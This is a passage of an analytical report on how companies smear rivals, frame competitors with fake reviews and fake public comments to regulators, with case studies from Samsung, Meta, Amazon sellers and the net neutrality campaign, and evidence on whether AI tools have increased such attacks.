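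Some of that material was false. In October 2021 the firm promoted reports of a "Slap a Teacher" challenge on TikTok, but no such challenge existed there, and the rumour had started on Facebook. It is unclear whether the firm knew this. Other material may have been sincere. In March 2022 the Denver Post printed a letter that the firm had helped to arrange, in which a worried new parent criticised TikTok's effect on children and praised Colorado's attorney general for joining an investigation of the company. If the parent was real and meant what the letter said, it misled readers only about who was behind it. The letter also put pressure on TikTok through a public official, so it was covert lobbying as well as an attack on a rival.

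Meta confirmed that it had hired Targeted Victory and defended the campaign. Its spokesman said that all platforms, including TikTok, should face scrutiny in line with their growth. Targeted Victory's chief executive said that the Post had mischaracterised the firm's work and that key points of the story were false, according to the Free Speech Project's *Facebook hires GOP consulting firm in DC area to smear rival TikTok*.

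### Framing a rival as a cheat

Amazon suspends independent sellers on its site if it catches them buying fake reviews. In August 2018 Zac Plansky, who ran a six-person business selling rifle scopes and other weapon accessories there, found 16 new five-star reviews of a scope that usually got one review a day. Many of them described a different scope. He reported them to Amazon, which removed most of them, but two weeks later it suspended him for manipulating reviews and froze his funds. Dzieza (2019), in *Self-Dealing In the $175 Billion Amazon Marketplace*, concluded that an unidentified rival had framed Plansky. Amazon rejected his first appeal, in which he had confessed to every minor lapse he could think of. He estimated that the suspension cost him about $150,000 in sales.

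In this trick the attacker wants the platform to notice that the reviews praising a rival are fake. Cynthia Stine, a consultant who helped with Plansky's appeal, told Dzieza that the more obviously fraudulent the reviews were, the better they worked. Anybody who sees bought praise will suspect the seller being praised rather than the attacker.

Tighter policing makes it more attractive to frame a rival by buying fake praise for it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a batch of fake reviews costs $200 and earns its buyer $5,000 if the platform misses it. If the platform notices, it suspends the seller who received the praise. That seller loses $50,000, and its nearest competitor gains $20,000 from customers who switch. The table shows a dishonest seller's average result under lax and strict policing, ignoring the small risk that somebody traces the framing.

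| The dishonest seller buys fake praise for... | Platform suspends 2% of sellers with such reviews | Platform suspends 40% |
|---|---|---|
| its own product | +$3,700 | −$17,200 |
| its rival's product | +$200 | +$7,800 |

Sellers can profit from buying favorable reviews for a competitor when the platform's crackdown on bought reviews is ruinous to those it catches. On a lax platform this can backfire, because reviews that go undetected help the competitor. Harsher penalties, like better detection, make the tactic more profitable, since a seller suspended for three months leaves more customers to pick up than one suspended for a week.

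Sellers have also used other marketplace rules against each other. After hoverboards began exploding in 2016 and Amazon became stricter about safety, some sellers bought their rivals' products, set them on fire and posted the photographs in reviews. One man trademarked the name of a competitor's shop and used Amazon's anti-counterfeiting programme to push the competitor off its own listings. The victim won a default judgment of $2 million but had little hope of collecting it. On the Chinese marketplace Taobao, a sportswear shop used forged authorisation papers and trademark certificates to report a rival that sold the same brand. In January 2019 the Hangzhou Internet Court ordered the sportswear shop to pay 2.1 million yuan, according to Rouse's *News & Cases from China* (2019).

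Some consultants allegedly went further and bribed Amazon staff. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six indicted in connection with multi-million dollar scheme to bribe Amazon employees* (2020) describes charges that they paid more than $100,000 to at least ten employees and contractors. In return, according to the indictment, insiders suspended competitors' accounts and shared details of Amazon's algorithms that helped the consultants flood rival listings with fake negative reviews.

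It is hard to judge how common framing was. Stine said she was seeing it more often, but she saw only sellers in trouble, and her firm charged $2,500 for each appeal. Amazon said bad actors made up a small fraction of activity on its site.

A platform could delete suspicious praise and punish a seller only when it has evidence that the seller ordered it. That would protect sellers like Plansky but also make it safer for dishonest sellers to buy praise for themselves. Pardoning sellers who report suspicious reviews has a similar weakness, because a cheat could buy a hundred reviews and report five of them as cover.

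AI-generated text would add little to the basic trick, which worked even with reviews that looked copied from another product. AI could help more with the versions that took more effort. An image generator could make it unnecessary to buy and burn a real product, and it could help forge the paperwork for a false complaint.

### How the cases compare

| Attacker and target | Size of attacker | Use of an agency | What was false or hidden | Route of discovery | Penalty |
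|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA against Virgin | Large | Consultant, role disputed | Claim that Branson had invented his allegations | Branson gathered evidence and sued | £610,000 in damages, up to £3 million in costs |
| Amway distributors against P&G | Four individuals | None | An invented confession on television | A voicemail message reached P&G | $19.25 million |
| Samsung against HTC | Large | Yes | The writers' pay, and some phone faults | Leaked documents, then payment records | NT$10 million ($340,000) |
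| Namyang against Maeil | Large | Yes | Who was posting and how many; a radiation risk | Maeil's complaint, then IP addresses | 30 million won for the chairman, less for three others |
| Qihoo against Tencent | Large | None, used its own software | Security dangers in QQ | Users could see the warnings, and Tencent sued | 5 million yuan and an apology |
| Facebook against Google | Large | Yes | The sponsor, and exaggerated privacy claims | A blogger published the pitch | Bad publicity |
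| Meta against TikTok | Large | Yes | The sponsor, and a craze that did not exist | Leaked emails | Bad publicity |
| Unknown seller against Plansky | Unknown | Unknown | Who wrote and paid for the reviews | Amazon suspended the victim | None known |

The large firms seldom invented a dramatic event. Facebook's agency exaggerated the faults of a real Google feature, and Namyang based its radiation scare on a real power plant. The boldest invention in the table, the television confession, came from an unknown author, and individual salespeople spread it.

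Samsung's claims about crashing phones and Qihoo's security warnings are serious counterexamples, because in both cases a large company told customers about faults that did not exist. But the supposed faults were small and technical, and ordinary buyers could not easily check them. Large firms seem to have avoided lies that a rival could publicly disprove, though they have not avoided invention altogether. The record probably understates how often they invented small faults, because false complaints, like fake reviews, are hard to expose, and AI is well suited to writing them.

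Using agencies put some distance between the clients and the campaigns but also created much of the evidence against them. Payments and progress reports tied Samsung to its writers, and IP addresses led the police to Namyang's agency. Facebook's campaigns failed because an agency emailed the wrong blogger in 2011 and somebody passed on internal emails in 2022. If software wrote the posts, there would be no student writers to confess, as they did in Taiwan, but a client that still hired an agency would leave invoices and emails.

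The penalties bore little relation to the size of the attacker. Four individual distributors faced an award more than 50 times as large as Samsung's fine. Victims sometimes made the consequences milder for the attacker. Maeil withdrew its complaint, HTC would not clarify the claims about its phones, and Branson reportedly told BA that if the campaign stopped, he would not sue in the United States, where competition law was stricter. They may have wanted to save on legal fees or to avoid repeating the rumours in front of their customers.

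Exposure did not reliably stop firms from trying again. Namyang's 2019 posts came after the incidents of 2009 and 2013. Seven years after the Burson-Marsteller affair, Facebook hired another public relations firm, Definers, to do opposition research on its critics, including the financier George Soros. Facebook's head of communications took the blame and left, according to Fortune's *Meta paid a consulting firm to sling mud at TikTok* (2022). The TikTok campaign followed within four years. Both companies knew from experience that such work could be exposed, so they probably expected to lose little if it was.

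## Has AI increased attacks on rivals?

The campaigns by Samsung, Namyang and others show that firms attack rivals, but not how often, or whether they do it more now than before ChatGPT. Detecting a change would require measuring the rate of attacks the same way before and after its release. Researchers have come closest with online reviews, because review sites hold millions of them and economists had found indirect ways to estimate how many were fake years before AI could write them.

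### Fake reviews before AI

Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, compared the reviews of 2,931 hotels on TripAdvisor and Expedia. Anyone with an email address could review a hotel on TripAdvisor. Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night at the hotel through the site in the previous six months, so a faker would have had to pay for a room and leave a credit card record. For each hotel, the researchers calculated how much larger the share of one- and two-star reviews was on TripAdvisor than on Expedia, without trying to identify individual fakes. They then checked whether this gap was wider for hotels with a competitor within half a kilometre.

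The average hotel had 120 TripAdvisor reviews, 30 of them with one or two stars. A hotel next to an independent hotel with a small owner had about six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. Independent hotels with small owners also had about seven more fake positive reviews of their own than chain hotels with large owners. This fits the break-even formula, since a fake review exposed at one hotel can damage the reputation of every other hotel the same company owns. These figures are differences between types of hotel, so the true totals were higher if the chains also faked reviews.

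The two sites' users might prefer different hotels. This is a serious problem for the self-praise result, because the estimated effects of a hotel's own type of owner roughly halved once the researchers accounted for features such as the hotel's age and price tier. It is a much smaller problem for the attack result, because TripAdvisor's users have no obvious reason to particularly dislike hotels next to a small independent one. The evidence for attacks is therefore sounder than the evidence for self-praise, although PhocusWire's *TripAdvisor responds to a provocative study of bogus online reviews* reports that the researchers thought there was somewhat more self-praise.

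*Fake It till you make it* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) studied restaurant reviews on Yelp, whose software hides reviews it considers suspicious. The paper treated these hidden reviews, about 16% of the total, as a stand-in for fakes. Restaurants that faced more competition received more unfavourable fake reviews. Chains were less likely to commit review fraud, and restaurants with few reviews or recent bad ones were more likely to. The method depends on Yelp's software identifying fakes correctly, but data from a sting in which Yelp caught businesses soliciting fake reviews supported the main results.

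On Amazon, sellers mostly bought praise for themselves. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio studied private Facebook groups where sellers offered to refund shoppers who bought a product and gave it five stars. Their research assistants found about 1,500 such products between October 2019 and June 2020. Almost none of the sellers were well-known brands. Their short summary, *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, reports that a product's average rating rose from 4.3 to a peak of 4.5 stars, and its weekly sales rose from around 16 units to roughly 20. When the sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell to 4.1 within eight weeks as more one-star reviews arrived.

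He and colleagues did not expect these sellers to buy fake complaints about rivals, because complaints cost more than praise. For a $25 product that costs $15 to make, their formula puts the cost of a bought five-star review at about $19, since the reviewer's purchase is also a sale and Amazon passes most of the money back to the seller. A bought one-star review of a rival's $25 product costs about $27, and the rival keeps the proceeds. Buying complaints one purchase at a time is therefore a poor investment, though some Amazon sellers attacked rivals anyway, according to the 2020 indictment over bribery of Amazon staff.

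AI changes little in that calculation, because nearly all the cost is the product, not the writing. It should matter more on sites that let anyone post, where a faker needs only an account and some text. But even there the writing was already cheap. Mayzlin and colleagues noted that people were advertising on Fiverr to write positive or negative hotel reviews for $5 each. At that price, the six extra bad reviews of a hotel next to a small independent one would have cost $30. An owner who wouldn't spend $30 to hurt the hotel next door is unlikely to start because AI makes the writing cheaper. AI should make more difference to somebody who wants hundreds of varied reviews, or reviews in a language they don't speak.

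### What happened on Trustpilot

Trustpilot accepts unverified reviews, so a rise in cheap attacks ought to show up there. Lerman and colleagues looked for one in the 13.8 million reviews described earlier. They listed ten dates in 2023 and 2024 on which OpenAI cut its prices for developers, released a new model, or both. They compared the seven days before each date with the seven days after, excluding the date itself. These windows contained 2.8 million reviews of about 72,000 companies.

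The researchers used verified reviews as the control group because a general problem, such as a bad week for parcel deliveries, should make verified and unverified reviews worse together. Unverified reviews were already about one star harsher, so the researchers measured only whether the difference grew. They also compared each company with itself, so a change in which companies received reviews would not distort the result.

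After an OpenAI announcement, the average unverified rating fell by 0.017 stars relative to verified ratings, which barely changed. The share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points. The effect came almost entirely from announcements of new models.

| Type of announcement | Number of dates | Average rating (stars) | One-star share (points) | Five-star share (points) |
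|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | −0.017 | +0.34 | −0.46 |
| New model only | 4 | −0.032 | +0.70 | −0.86 |
| Price cut only | 4 | −0.005 | −0.02 | −0.16 |
| Both | 2 | −0.011 | +0.20 | −0.34 |

Only the results in the first two rows are statistically significant. It isn't surprising that price cuts made no difference. The average review on the site has 33 words, and in March 2023 OpenAI's main cheap model cost $0.002 for 1,000 tokens, which is roughly 750 words. Ten thousand reviews would have cost about a dollar, plus a little for the instructions, so halving the price would have saved a faker only about 50 cents.

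The average effect is small. Spread evenly across all reviews, it would mean about 1,900 additional one-star reviews among some 560,000 unverified reviews written in the ten weeks after the announcements. But a few severe attacks could produce the same average. If 1% of the companies accounted for the whole decline, their unverified ratings would have dropped by about 1.7 stars.

### Did rivals write the harsher reviews?

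Lerman and colleagues think firms probably used AI more to attack competitors than to praise themselves, and their argument about incentives is reasonable. If the site notices fake praise, the firm being praised is the obvious suspect, whereas a fake complaint could have come from any competitor. Lerman and colleagues add that a detailed, believable complaint may be harder to write than generic praise, so better models would help more with complaints.

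But the reviewers are unknown, and the pattern across announcements fits angry customers about as well as rivals. OpenAI's price cuts applied to developers who run its models through their own programs. A customer using ChatGPT to write a complaint never pays those prices, but benefits when ChatGPT gets a better model. People who feel cheated are also more likely to post unverified reviews, partly because businesses tend to invite satisfied customers to leave verified ones.

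The individual release dates fit poorly with both explanations. GPT-4o mini, released on 18 July 2024, would have been more useful to a faker or an annoyed customer than o1-mini, released on 12 September. GPT-4o mini suited anyone who wanted a lot of text and cost about a thirtieth as much as GPT-4o had two months earlier, while o1-mini was built for reasoning about maths and code rather than for writing prose. Yet after GPT-4o mini's release the average rating fell by only 0.012 stars and the one-star share did not rise. The clearest statistical signal followed o1-mini's release, when ratings fell by 0.036 stars.

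The timing is also odd, because the effect was strongest three to five days after an announcement and then faded, while a better writing tool should stay useful and have a lasting effect. The researchers interpret the brief dip as a concentrated wave of fake reviews. After releases, they did find slightly more days on which a company received 20 to 99 reviews of the same kind, which could be a sign of coordination. But this measure counts praise and complaints together, so it can't show that the waves were attacks.

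The researchers expected AI-written reviews to resemble one another, but the unverified reviews did not become more alike, or longer. The share of one-star reviews rose, but their number did not. The count is unreliable, because the numbers of verified and unverified reviews were already diverging before the announcements. Still, if the count is right, the share may have risen because there were fewer positive reviews rather than more complaints.

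Trustpilot's own filter could produce that pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model leads fakers to post 100 extra five-star reviews and 20 extra one-star reviews. If the filter deletes 90 of the five-star reviews and none of the one-star reviews, 10 fakes that praise and 20 that attack remain. Anyone studying those would conclude that fakers mainly attack, when most were praising themselves. Lerman and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may catch self-praise more readily. They doubt that a change in filtering explains the whole effect, because it was concentrated among companies with the fewest and the most reviews, and a general change should have affected companies of every size.

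I find that reply only partly convincing. The researchers suggest that small companies are the easiest to damage and large ones the most worth damaging, but they could have explained an effect on medium-sized companies just as easily. The comparison also sorts companies by their number of reviews, which doesn't show who attacked them. The hotel study's method would be a better test. If competitors wrote the reviews, companies with close competitors should have suffered more after a release than companies without any.

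Other evidence since ChatGPT's release points towards fake praise rather than attacks. Gambetti and Han (2023) found that AI-generated reviews often gave higher ratings than authentic ones and appeared more often on the pages of less busy businesses. The provider in Singapore allegedly sold AI-written reviews to businesses that wanted to promote themselves. The Trustpilot result is a reason to suspect that AI has increased attacks on rivals, but it is too indirect to establish this.

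### Can anyone spot an AI-written review?

Readers seem unable to recognise AI-written reviews, so cheap fakes could do harm. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked people to tell real product reviews from AI-written ones. Participants were right 50.8% of the time, when guessing would have scored 50%. AI models given the same task did no better and sometimes did worse.

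People were too suspicious of praise and too trusting of fake complaints, while the models tended to accept reviews as genuine and relied on superficial features such as length. The human mistakes matter more here because they make a fake complaint about a rival more likely to fool a shopper than fake praise from the firm itself. Under the break-even formula, that raises the chance that an attack works.

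Detection tools built for the job may do better. Meng and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model trained to recognise AI-written reviews succeeded where people struggled. They also cite research suggesting that such tools can fail when the model that wrote the text is unknown. Wording will probably be an even poorer clue with newer models. Trustpilot's automated system also looks for suspicious behaviour, such as unusual or coordinated reviewing activity, which a faker can't hide just by writing better.

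Meng and colleagues conclude that review sites are open to automated fraud unless they reliably check that reviewers bought the product. This check would not have stopped the Facebook groups, where every five-star review came from a real buyer. It works better against attacks, because a fake complaint then costs more than the product itself instead of almost nothing.

Fake reviews can hurt even a firm that nobody attacks. In experiments by Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, shoppers repeatedly fell for products with fake reviews or suspected honest products of having them, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

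### AI smears and China's carmakers

Outside reviews, the clearest recent reports of AI-made attacks on businesses come from China's car industry. On 11 June 2026 the carmaker Li Auto announced that it had reported a media company in Jiangxi province to the police, accusing the company of using AI to mass-produce false content about Li Auto. According to 凤凰网科技's *理想汽车法务部：江西一公司用AI批量造谣，已报案* (2026), Li Auto said that the authorities had dealt with the case and that the media company had publicly apologised. So it is fairly certain who produced the material, but the announcement did not name a client.

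BYD, another Chinese carmaker, made a much larger accusation on 13 November. It said that dozens of agencies that manage social media accounts were involved in smearing it, and that some of their accounts had used AI to write articles with near-identical headlines and wording. Some of these claimed to debunk rumours about BYD while spreading them. *用AI生成黑比亚迪的同质化内容，算黑公关线索吗？* (洗车日, 2026) reported that BYD was offering between 500,000 and 5 million yuan for evidence of organised smears, and suggested that people send in chat records, contracts and proof of payment. It is a weak source because AI wrote it from public information, according to a note at the end. If it is right, BYD was still looking for evidence of who, if anyone, had paid for the articles.

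Later that month, the Polish site Interia reported in *Hejtowali chińskie auta w internecie. Trzy osoby zatrzymane przez policję* that Chinese police had detained three people over online attacks on BYD's cars. The detentions are stronger evidence of these people's involvement than a company's complaint, but they do not show that a competitor hired them.

The other carmakers may have had no part in this. A dramatic story about a famous car brand attracts readers, so an agency that earns money from traffic has a reason to publish a hundred versions of it even without a client. AI makes that business cheaper too. Chinese police described similar motives in August 2026, when they published 14 cases of false rumours about companies. 金融界's *编造智驾事故、AI生成假车祸视频，多人因编造涉企谣言被罚* (2026) reproduced the police descriptions. In the first six cases, all involving cars or car companies, police said four people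 wanted attention and followers and two were venting their feelings. They did not link any of these cases to a competitor.

In some of the 14 cases people used AI to make false content, and in others they made false claims about AI. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) described a man in Henan province who used AI to make a video of a car crash that never happened and posted it on the video site Douyin. A man in Jiangsu falsely claimed that a company's genuine video of a drifting car was AI-generated. This kind of smear requires no software, and people are more likely to believe it as they get used to fakes. Most of those involved received administrative penalties. Police also investigated more than 170 cases of AI-generated rumours of all kinds, not just those about businesses, in the first half of 2026.

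One of the six cases makes the list weaker evidence that rivals are innocent. Shanghai police took criminal measures against a man partly for claiming that a company had organised a smear campaign against its competitors, which the police said he had invented. If people risk arrest for making such accusations without proof, fewer will make them, including some whose accusations are true. *從價格戰到抹黑戰 中國車企競爭白熱化* (2026), in the Taiwanese edition of The Epoch Times (台灣大紀元), a newspaper strongly opposed to the Chinese government, quoted industry insiders who said that carmakers disparage each other and that paid posters join in. Their claim is plausible, given what Samsung and Namyang did, but it is only an allegation.

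The table grades each case by how well the evidence identifies the people who made the material and whoever paid for it.

| Case | Who made it | Who paid | Evidence that a rival was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsher Trustpilot reviews, 2023–24 | Unknown | Unknown | Weak, from statistics only |
| AI content about Li Auto | A media company that apologised | Unknown | Weak, though the maker is known |
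| AI articles about BYD | Agencies, according to BYD | Unknown | Weak, an accusation by the victim |
| Online attacks on BYD | Three people detained by police | Unknown | Weak |
| Fake crash video in Henan | A man identified by police | No client reported | None |
| Carmakers running each other down | Unnamed posters | Carmakers, according to insiders | Very weak, an allegation only |

None of these cases has evidence nearly as strong as in the Samsung and Namyang cases, where investigators traced the posts to the firm's agency. Namyang's campaign took more than a year to become public, so the client behind a campaign from the summer of 2026, if there is one, might not be known until 2027 or later.

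### The missing fake executives

None of these cases involves a large company faking the voice or image of a rival's executive, and no confirmed example has become widely known since voice cloning became cheap. How strongly this suggests that companies haven't tried it depends on how often such a fake would be exposed and traced to the company that ordered it. If investigators would manage this half the time, there would be only a 3% chance that none of five attempts had come to light. If they would succeed only one time in twenty, companies could have tried it about 60 times before the lack of known cases became similarly surprising.

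Even 60 attempts would be very few among the world's many thousands of large companies, so the tactic is probably rare. But one in twenty may be too high for fakes that never reach the public. A company could use a cloned voice in a phone call to a rival's supplier, and the supplier might stop giving the rival credit without ever mentioning the call. The absence of known cases is therefore much weaker evidence about private calls than about published recordings.

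## How have firms faked public opinion before regulators?

A fake letter to a US regulator usually ends up on a government website, whereas a cloned voice on a private phone call may leave no public trace. Before a federal agency issues a rule, it has to publish a proposal, accept comments from anyone, usually for 30 to 60 days, and consider them. Because the comments are public, journalists and state investigators could examine in detail the largest known case of faked support, the 2017 campaign against net neutrality.

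### The net neutrality comments

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments the FCC received on its plan to repeal net neutrality were fake. Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on the campaign behind more than 8.5 million of them, or about 50 cents per comment (Arbel 2021, *New York Attorney General*). The campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress.

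The campaign was supposed to sign up real supporters. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), the group hired six lead generators, companies that collect and sell people's contact details. Most of the comments were to come from people who would see a request to oppose net neutrality while claiming online rewards, such as discounted children's films or free trials of male enhancement products, Law & Crime explained. But nearly every lead generator invented the replies, Insurance Journal (2023) reported. One comment urged repeal in the name of a New York man who had been dead for seven years.

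The firm that faked a comment could be several contracts away from the industry that paid for it. BuzzFeed News' *The New Way To Hack Democracy*, a 2019 investigation, traced one such chain. Broadband for America hired the political strategist Ralph Reed, who used a consultancy called Media Bridge, which hired LCX Digital, a small advertising company in California. LCX said its adverts had persuaded 1.5 million people to comment, but none of them had agreed to. According to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*, James's investigators found that LCX had copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from records stolen and dumped online in 2016, and had reused most of the rest from an earlier FCC campaign.

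The journalists had already worked out much of this by checking the commenters' email addresses against known data breaches. In the batch that Media Bridge uploaded, 94% of the addresses appeared in a single breach, while no other major uploader's batch overlapped with that breach by more than 50%. Media Bridge denied fraud and said a high match rate was a sign of validity, because most Americans appear in breached databases. That doesn't explain why so many of the addresses came from the same breach, or why a spot check found identical details in the comments and the breach, including a street address with underscores instead of spaces. The breach also listed a "Luke Skywalker" of Marietta, Georgia, and a comment opposing net neutrality was filed under that name.

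James's office found no evidence that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm knew directly of the fraud, so it did not find that they had broken New York law. It criticised the campaign's organisers for ignoring warning signs and hiding the industry's role. Under the four-part test, the contractors lied about the speakers and their number. The clients may have believed that every comment was genuine, but they still hid the sponsor.

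The contractors settled over the fraud in two rounds, in 2021 and 2023. The sums they paid include penalties and profits they had to hand back.

| Company | Fake net neutrality comments | Payment | Payment per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | About 4.8 million | $3.7 million | 77 cents |
| Opt-Intelligence | Over 250,000 | $550,000 | Up to $2.20 |
| React2Media | About 329,000 | $150,000 | 46 cents |
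| LCX | 1.5 million | $500,000 | 33 cents |
| Lead ID | 1.5 million | $30,000 | 2 cents |
| Ifficient, an intermediary | Over 840,000, from firms it hired | $85,000 | 10 cents |
| Broadband for America and its members | Paid for the campaign | None | None |

Several of these firms also faked messages in other campaigns, so their penalty per fake was even lower than the table suggests. LCX, for example, fabricated responses behind another 900,000 or so comments to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the agency that manages offshore energy. The contractors paid about $5 million in penalties, slightly more than the industry had spent on the campaign. That might deter a lead generator, but a client that asks its contractors no awkward questions has much less to fear, because it mostly risks bad publicity.

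Fake comments supporting net neutrality outnumbered those opposing it, 9.3 million to 8.5 million. One 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million of the supporting comments, and James's office could not identify the source of the other 1.6 million, many of which gave addresses outside the United States. So five years before ChatGPT, a teenager could produce almost as many comments as a $4.2 million industry campaign. The industry campaign paid for real people's names, which made its comments look more believable than comments under invented names.

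### The same contractors and a power company

The net neutrality contractors had other clients. In February 2018, South Carolina lawmakers received a flood of emails opposing legislation that, according to the emails, would endanger the sale of the utility Scana to Dominion Energy. Gary Simrill, the House majority leader, was surprised to get a form letter from a close friend he had seen that week. He phoned the friend, who said somebody was impersonating him. Simrill told BuzzFeed News that none of his Republican colleagues could find a constituent who had sent one of the emails.

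The Consumer Energy Alliance, an industry group whose members include Dominion, had solicited the letters. A source told BuzzFeed News that the alliance had hired Media Bridge, which had again used LCX. The alliance asked the state attorney general to investigate, said it had found discrepancies in its vendors' data, and stopped commissioning such letters until better safeguards existed. BuzzFeed News reported no penalty and no evidence that Dominion knew the letters were fake.

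Simrill said that the affair had "poisoned the well", because he now wondered whether each email came from someone who really needed help. The astroturf model predicts this loss of trust. A fake campaign also harms honest constituents, even when the official spots it.

### Paying real allies

Companies can fund real groups to support them instead of inventing supporters. Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts that firms will secretly pay sympathetic groups to lobby, and Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues looked for signs of this in US rulemaking in *Hall of Mirrors* (2021). They used tax filings to find which nonprofits had received grants from the charitable foundations of companies that appeared in the Fortune 500 or S&P 500 between 1995 and 2016. They then matched these grants to comments that the companies and nonprofits sent to federal agencies from 2003 to 2016. The sample contained 892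 companies and 11,002 nonprofits that had commented at least once.

In the year after a company donated to a nonprofit, the nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as the company. An oil company and a business-friendly think tank might often comment on the same rules without any payment, so the researchers compared each pair with itself over time to control for constant shared interests. The nonprofit's comments were also more similar to the company's than other comments on the same rule were, especially just after a donation.

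The researchers discuss two explanations. Companies may be buying comments, or they may be funding groups that already agree with them so that these groups can afford to take part. The second seems more innocent, but it still misleads an official who doesn't know about the grant and takes the nonprofit's decision to comment as an independent sign of concern. The statistics can't fully separate the two. To help only like-minded groups, a company would have to identify, rule by rule, which nonprofits were about to agree with it, and the researchers doubt that companies target donations so precisely.

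The practice is common on important rules. For every five company comments on rules the government classes as significant, agencies received about three from nonprofits with a financial tie to a company commenting on the same rule. The average company gave $9 million a year, but only about $700,000 of that went to nonprofits that commented on the same rules as the company. These figures exclude money that companies or their executives gave directly, which is harder to trace and so better suited to a company with something to hide.

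Bertrand and colleagues also collected cases where the exchange was more explicit. In 2014, Florida Power and Light doubled its donations to the state branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, while asking regulators to restrict rooftop solar power and weaken energy-efficiency goals. That year the branch filed supportive comments copied word for word from the company's lobbying materials. The regulators cited them in a ruling that cut the efficiency goals by 90%. The branch's director later said that it had to support the utility's position "if we wanted the money".

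In Ohio in 2019, several recipients of a power company's donations submitted written testimony supporting a bailout of FirstEnergy Solutions, a bankrupt utility. Metadata showed that a lobbyist for the utility had created all of the files. This is much stronger evidence than similar wording, though the recipients may still have agreed with everything the lobbyist wrote.

The speakers in these cases were real, and their number was not inflated. Only the sponsor was hidden, and company grants to charities are legal. Exposure can also hurt such an ally more than the company funding it. When AT&T wanted to buy T-Mobile, the gay rights organisation GLAAD endorsed the deal without telling the FCC that it had received AT&T money. GLAAD's president and six board members resigned after the story came out.

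### Does the number of letters matter?

Officials say they weigh arguments rather than count letters, and most of the research supports them. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (2019) describes a study of comments on 21 EPA rules. The study compared 720 campaigns of identical or near-identical letters with 417 comments that companies and organisations had written themselves. The agency acknowledged both about equally often, but its response documents referred to the organisations' comments 14 times on average and to the campaigns three times. Changes in the final rules matched the organisations' requests 42% of the time and the campaigns' requests 26% of the time.

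This comparison exaggerates the weakness of form letters. Of 691 campaigns that the Center's researchers sorted by sponsor, environmental groups ran 411 and industry ran 198. Most campaigns pushed for stricter rules, while regulated companies asked for lighter requirements or later deadlines, so some of the gap could reflect what each side wanted instead of how it asked. Campaign organisers also often send a long technical comment of their own and use the form letters to support it.

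*Policy Influence*, a study of rules from two dozen agencies, groups organisations that lobbied together and compares coalitions that ran mass campaigns with those that did not. Coders scored how closely each final rule matched a coalition's demands, from −2 for a total loss to 2 for a total success. The analysis of 228 coalitions found little evidence that mass campaigns helped. But only 11 of the coalitions representing private interests ran one, which is too few to rule out a useful effect for business. In one of the largest campaigns, payday lenders generated over a million comments. They got the rule weakened somewhat but didn't stop it.

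Letters may work better on politicians than on agencies. The same study found that members of Congress were more likely to intervene in rules that attracted mass campaigns, and that coalitions with more legislators on their side did better. Legislators also sided disproportionately with business. The letters may not have caused the intervention, since public attention could have drawn in both the letter writers and the politicians. Still, the half million fake letters that the broadband campaign sent to Congress may have helped it more than the millions it sent to the FCC. It is uncertain how much such politicians can achieve. Kinnard (2026) found that the SEC, a US financial regulator, responded to the quality of comments from members of Congress, not to how powerful the members were.

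A newer study, Fan and Yao's *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), examined individual requirements, such as a deadline or a pollution limit, instead of whole rules. It used AI to extract 12,243 proposed requirements from EPA rules and match them to public comments. The agency revised 69% of the requirements that five or more commenters had addressed and 52% of the others. Within any one rule, the difference was too uncertain to count as an effect, so the most debated rules may simply be the ones that change most. Whether commenters supported or opposed a requirement made no clear difference, although opposition should have led to more changes if officials were counting votes. Most revisions were to requirements that no commenter had mentioned.

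Even detailed comments often change little. *When Will They Listen?*, a paper on rules with large economic effects, reports that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised, but were much more willing to clarify wording than to alter policy. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text. Agencies often mention comments they reject, because a record of having considered everything helps them in court. Bertrand and colleagues' third main result was that an agency's explanation of a final rule used language closer to a company's comment when a recent grantee had commented too. This shows that the company got more attention, but not necessarily a more favorable rule.

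Tran and colleagues also cite work by the political scientist Susan Yackee and others, which found that agencies responded to both the number and the content of comments and that businesses had disproportionate influence. A campaign can also be worth its cost even if its effect is too small for any of these studies to detect. If repealing a rule were worth $1 billion to an industry (an invented figure), a $4.2 million campaign would break even by raising the chance of repeal by 0.42 percentage points, which a comparison of a few hundred coalitions would not detect.

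### Changing a decision or covering for one

The net neutrality comments almost certainly did not change the FCC's decisions, which followed party control of the commission. In 2015 a Democratic majority adopted the rules by three votes to two, although a conservative group claimed a "landslide" of comments against them. In December 2017 a Republican majority repealed them, again by three votes to two along party lines, although the data scientist Jeff Kao estimated that 99.7% of the comments that were neither duplicates nor prewritten supported keeping them.

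The industry's own emails suggest that it already expected the repeal and wanted political cover for it. One executive, himself a former FCC chairman, told colleagues that the aim was to let the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, talk about how many comments supported him. Such cover gives an official an answer to hostile questions and makes an unpopular decision look contested. A company might reasonably pay for that, but the repeal isn't proof that fake comments work.

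The Florida ruling is more likely to have been changed, because the commission cited the NAACP branch's comments by name and officials would not expect such a group to side with a utility. It isn't proof either, since the utility was also lobbying the commission directly and nobody knows how the commissioners would have ruled without the branch's support. The payday lenders probably influenced their rule, which ended up weaker than the proposal, but they also had lawyers and technical arguments, and their comments weren't necessarily fake.

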